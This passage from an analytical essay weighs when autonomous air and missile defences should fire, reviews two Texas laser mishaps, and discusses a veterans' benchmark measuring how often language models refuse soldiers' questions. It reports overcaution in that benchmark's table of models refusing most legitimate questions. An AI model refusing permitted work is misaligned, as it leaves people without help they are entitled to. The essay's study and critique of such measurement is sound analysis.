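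The first example is mostly right about deaths from a mistaken shot, because the system would not hit an airliner in space. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warhead would kill 100,000 people. Mistakenly intercepting a foreign satellite launch would kill nobody directly, but would have a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills 50 million. The average loss from the mistake is then 5,000 lives and the refusal threshold is about 0.95, so the system should fire even at an object that is probably harmless.

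But the system should not fire at every warning. If there is one real attack a century, as assumed for launch orders, the American record of false alarms gives a q of 0.9999 for a single peacetime warning, which is above even this very permissive threshold. Once satellites and radars have independently confirmed the attack, q falls to about 0.01 and the system should fire. So an intercept in space is low-risk only if the system waits for a second sensor, and waiting uses up some of the 90 seconds. Hypersonic gliders also spend much of their flight inside the atmosphere, where aircraft may be flying near the interceptor.

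A space-based shield for the whole country would probably need senior review under the directive, since it would be hard to classify as local defence of an installation. The laser would be exempt from that review as long as a soldier supervises it.

Two incidents in Texas tested the laser example within weeks of the interview. In February 2026, the aviation authority abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso after border officers used an anti-drone laser borrowed from the military, reportedly against what turned out to be a party balloon. Later that month, the military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock. Members of Congress who disclosed the second incident blamed poor coordination between the agencies. The agencies' joint statement described the drone only as seemingly threatening.

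People operated these lasers, so the incidents are not evidence about an AI's judgement. They partly support Michael, because nobody was hurt and the losses were a balloon and a drone. But they also show that q can be high in ordinary conditions, even for a drone owned by one's own government. Nobody can calculate an error rate from two mistakes without knowing how many shots were correct.

How much such mistakes matter depends on what else is flying. Suppose an attacking drone would kill one person on average, and that around a remote base nine in ten harmless objects are balloons or uncrewed drones and the tenth is a light aircraft with two people aboard. If every hit is fatal, a wrongful shot kills 0.2 people on average, and the threshold is 1/1.2, or 0.83. Near a busy airport, one harmless object in 50 might be an airliner carrying 150 people. If the beam could make it crash, perhaps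 by dazzling the pilots, that alone would add three deaths to the average and lower the threshold to about 0.24. The beam also continues past a target it misses. Michael's example therefore holds for an isolated base in closed airspace but much less well for El Paso.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a November memo is meant to shorten the department's long approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Faster approval should help bases like Tower 22, which had asked for a system to shoot down drones but had not received one. But it will also put lasers and interceptors in more places with friendly traffic, so mistakes could become more frequent even if each weapon is as accurate as before.

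### A refusal test written by veterans

Those who want fewer limits on military AI can cite measurements of how often commercial models refuse soldiers' questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI help. They aimed for questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that current models were likely to refuse.

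Most models refused many of the questions. The table shows the share of questions each model refused for safety or policy reasons and the share it answered. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question, gave a blank response or lacked the knowledge to answer.

| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% |
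| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |

The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and had another language model classify the replies that contained one. Three judging models agreed at least 98.6% of the time. This agreement doesn't establish that they were accurate, because all three might share a mistake, and the researchers had not yet compared the judges with answers labelled by people.

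Extra reasoning may make refusals more common. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the questions when it answered directly and 83% when it reasoned first. One comparison is weak evidence, but designers have reason to test a refusing AI at the speed its mission will require.

All the paper's authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds the military models in the test, so the company stands to gain if the armed forces conclude that general-purpose models are unsuitable. One of its own models refused 96.7% of the questions, almost exactly as many as the public OpenAI model the company based it on, while another refused 33.8%. The commercial interest is more visible in the paper's goal of "zero refusals" and does not make the counts wrong.

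Refusal rates depend largely on which questions are asked. Johns and colleagues kept violent wording out of their questions on military law and ethics, and the model that refused most often refused only 1.7% of them. When FitzGerald and colleagues had language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, every model tested refused a smaller share of the variations than of the originals, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 80.5%. Neither test measures how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal week. If one question in a hundred resembled the veterans' 221, and GPT-5.2 refused 95% of those and nothing else, it would refuse about 1% of all questions.

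The benchmark also measures only wrongful refusals, not wrongful compliance. The veterans considered every question legitimate, so a model that would help with anything, including a massacre, would get a perfect score. A model that never refuses effectively has a threshold of 1, which is right under the cost rule only when wrongful compliance does no harm.

Answering questions is also a different task from firing weapons. A soldier whose question the model declines can rephrase it or look in a manual. The questions came as text, without radar tracks, a deadline or a standing order such as "weapons tight". The public models came out in 2024 and 2025. A refusal rate of 95% is a good reason not to rely on GPT-5.2 for advice on explosives or enemy tactics, but it is no basis for predicting how often a missile defence system would wrongly hold fire.
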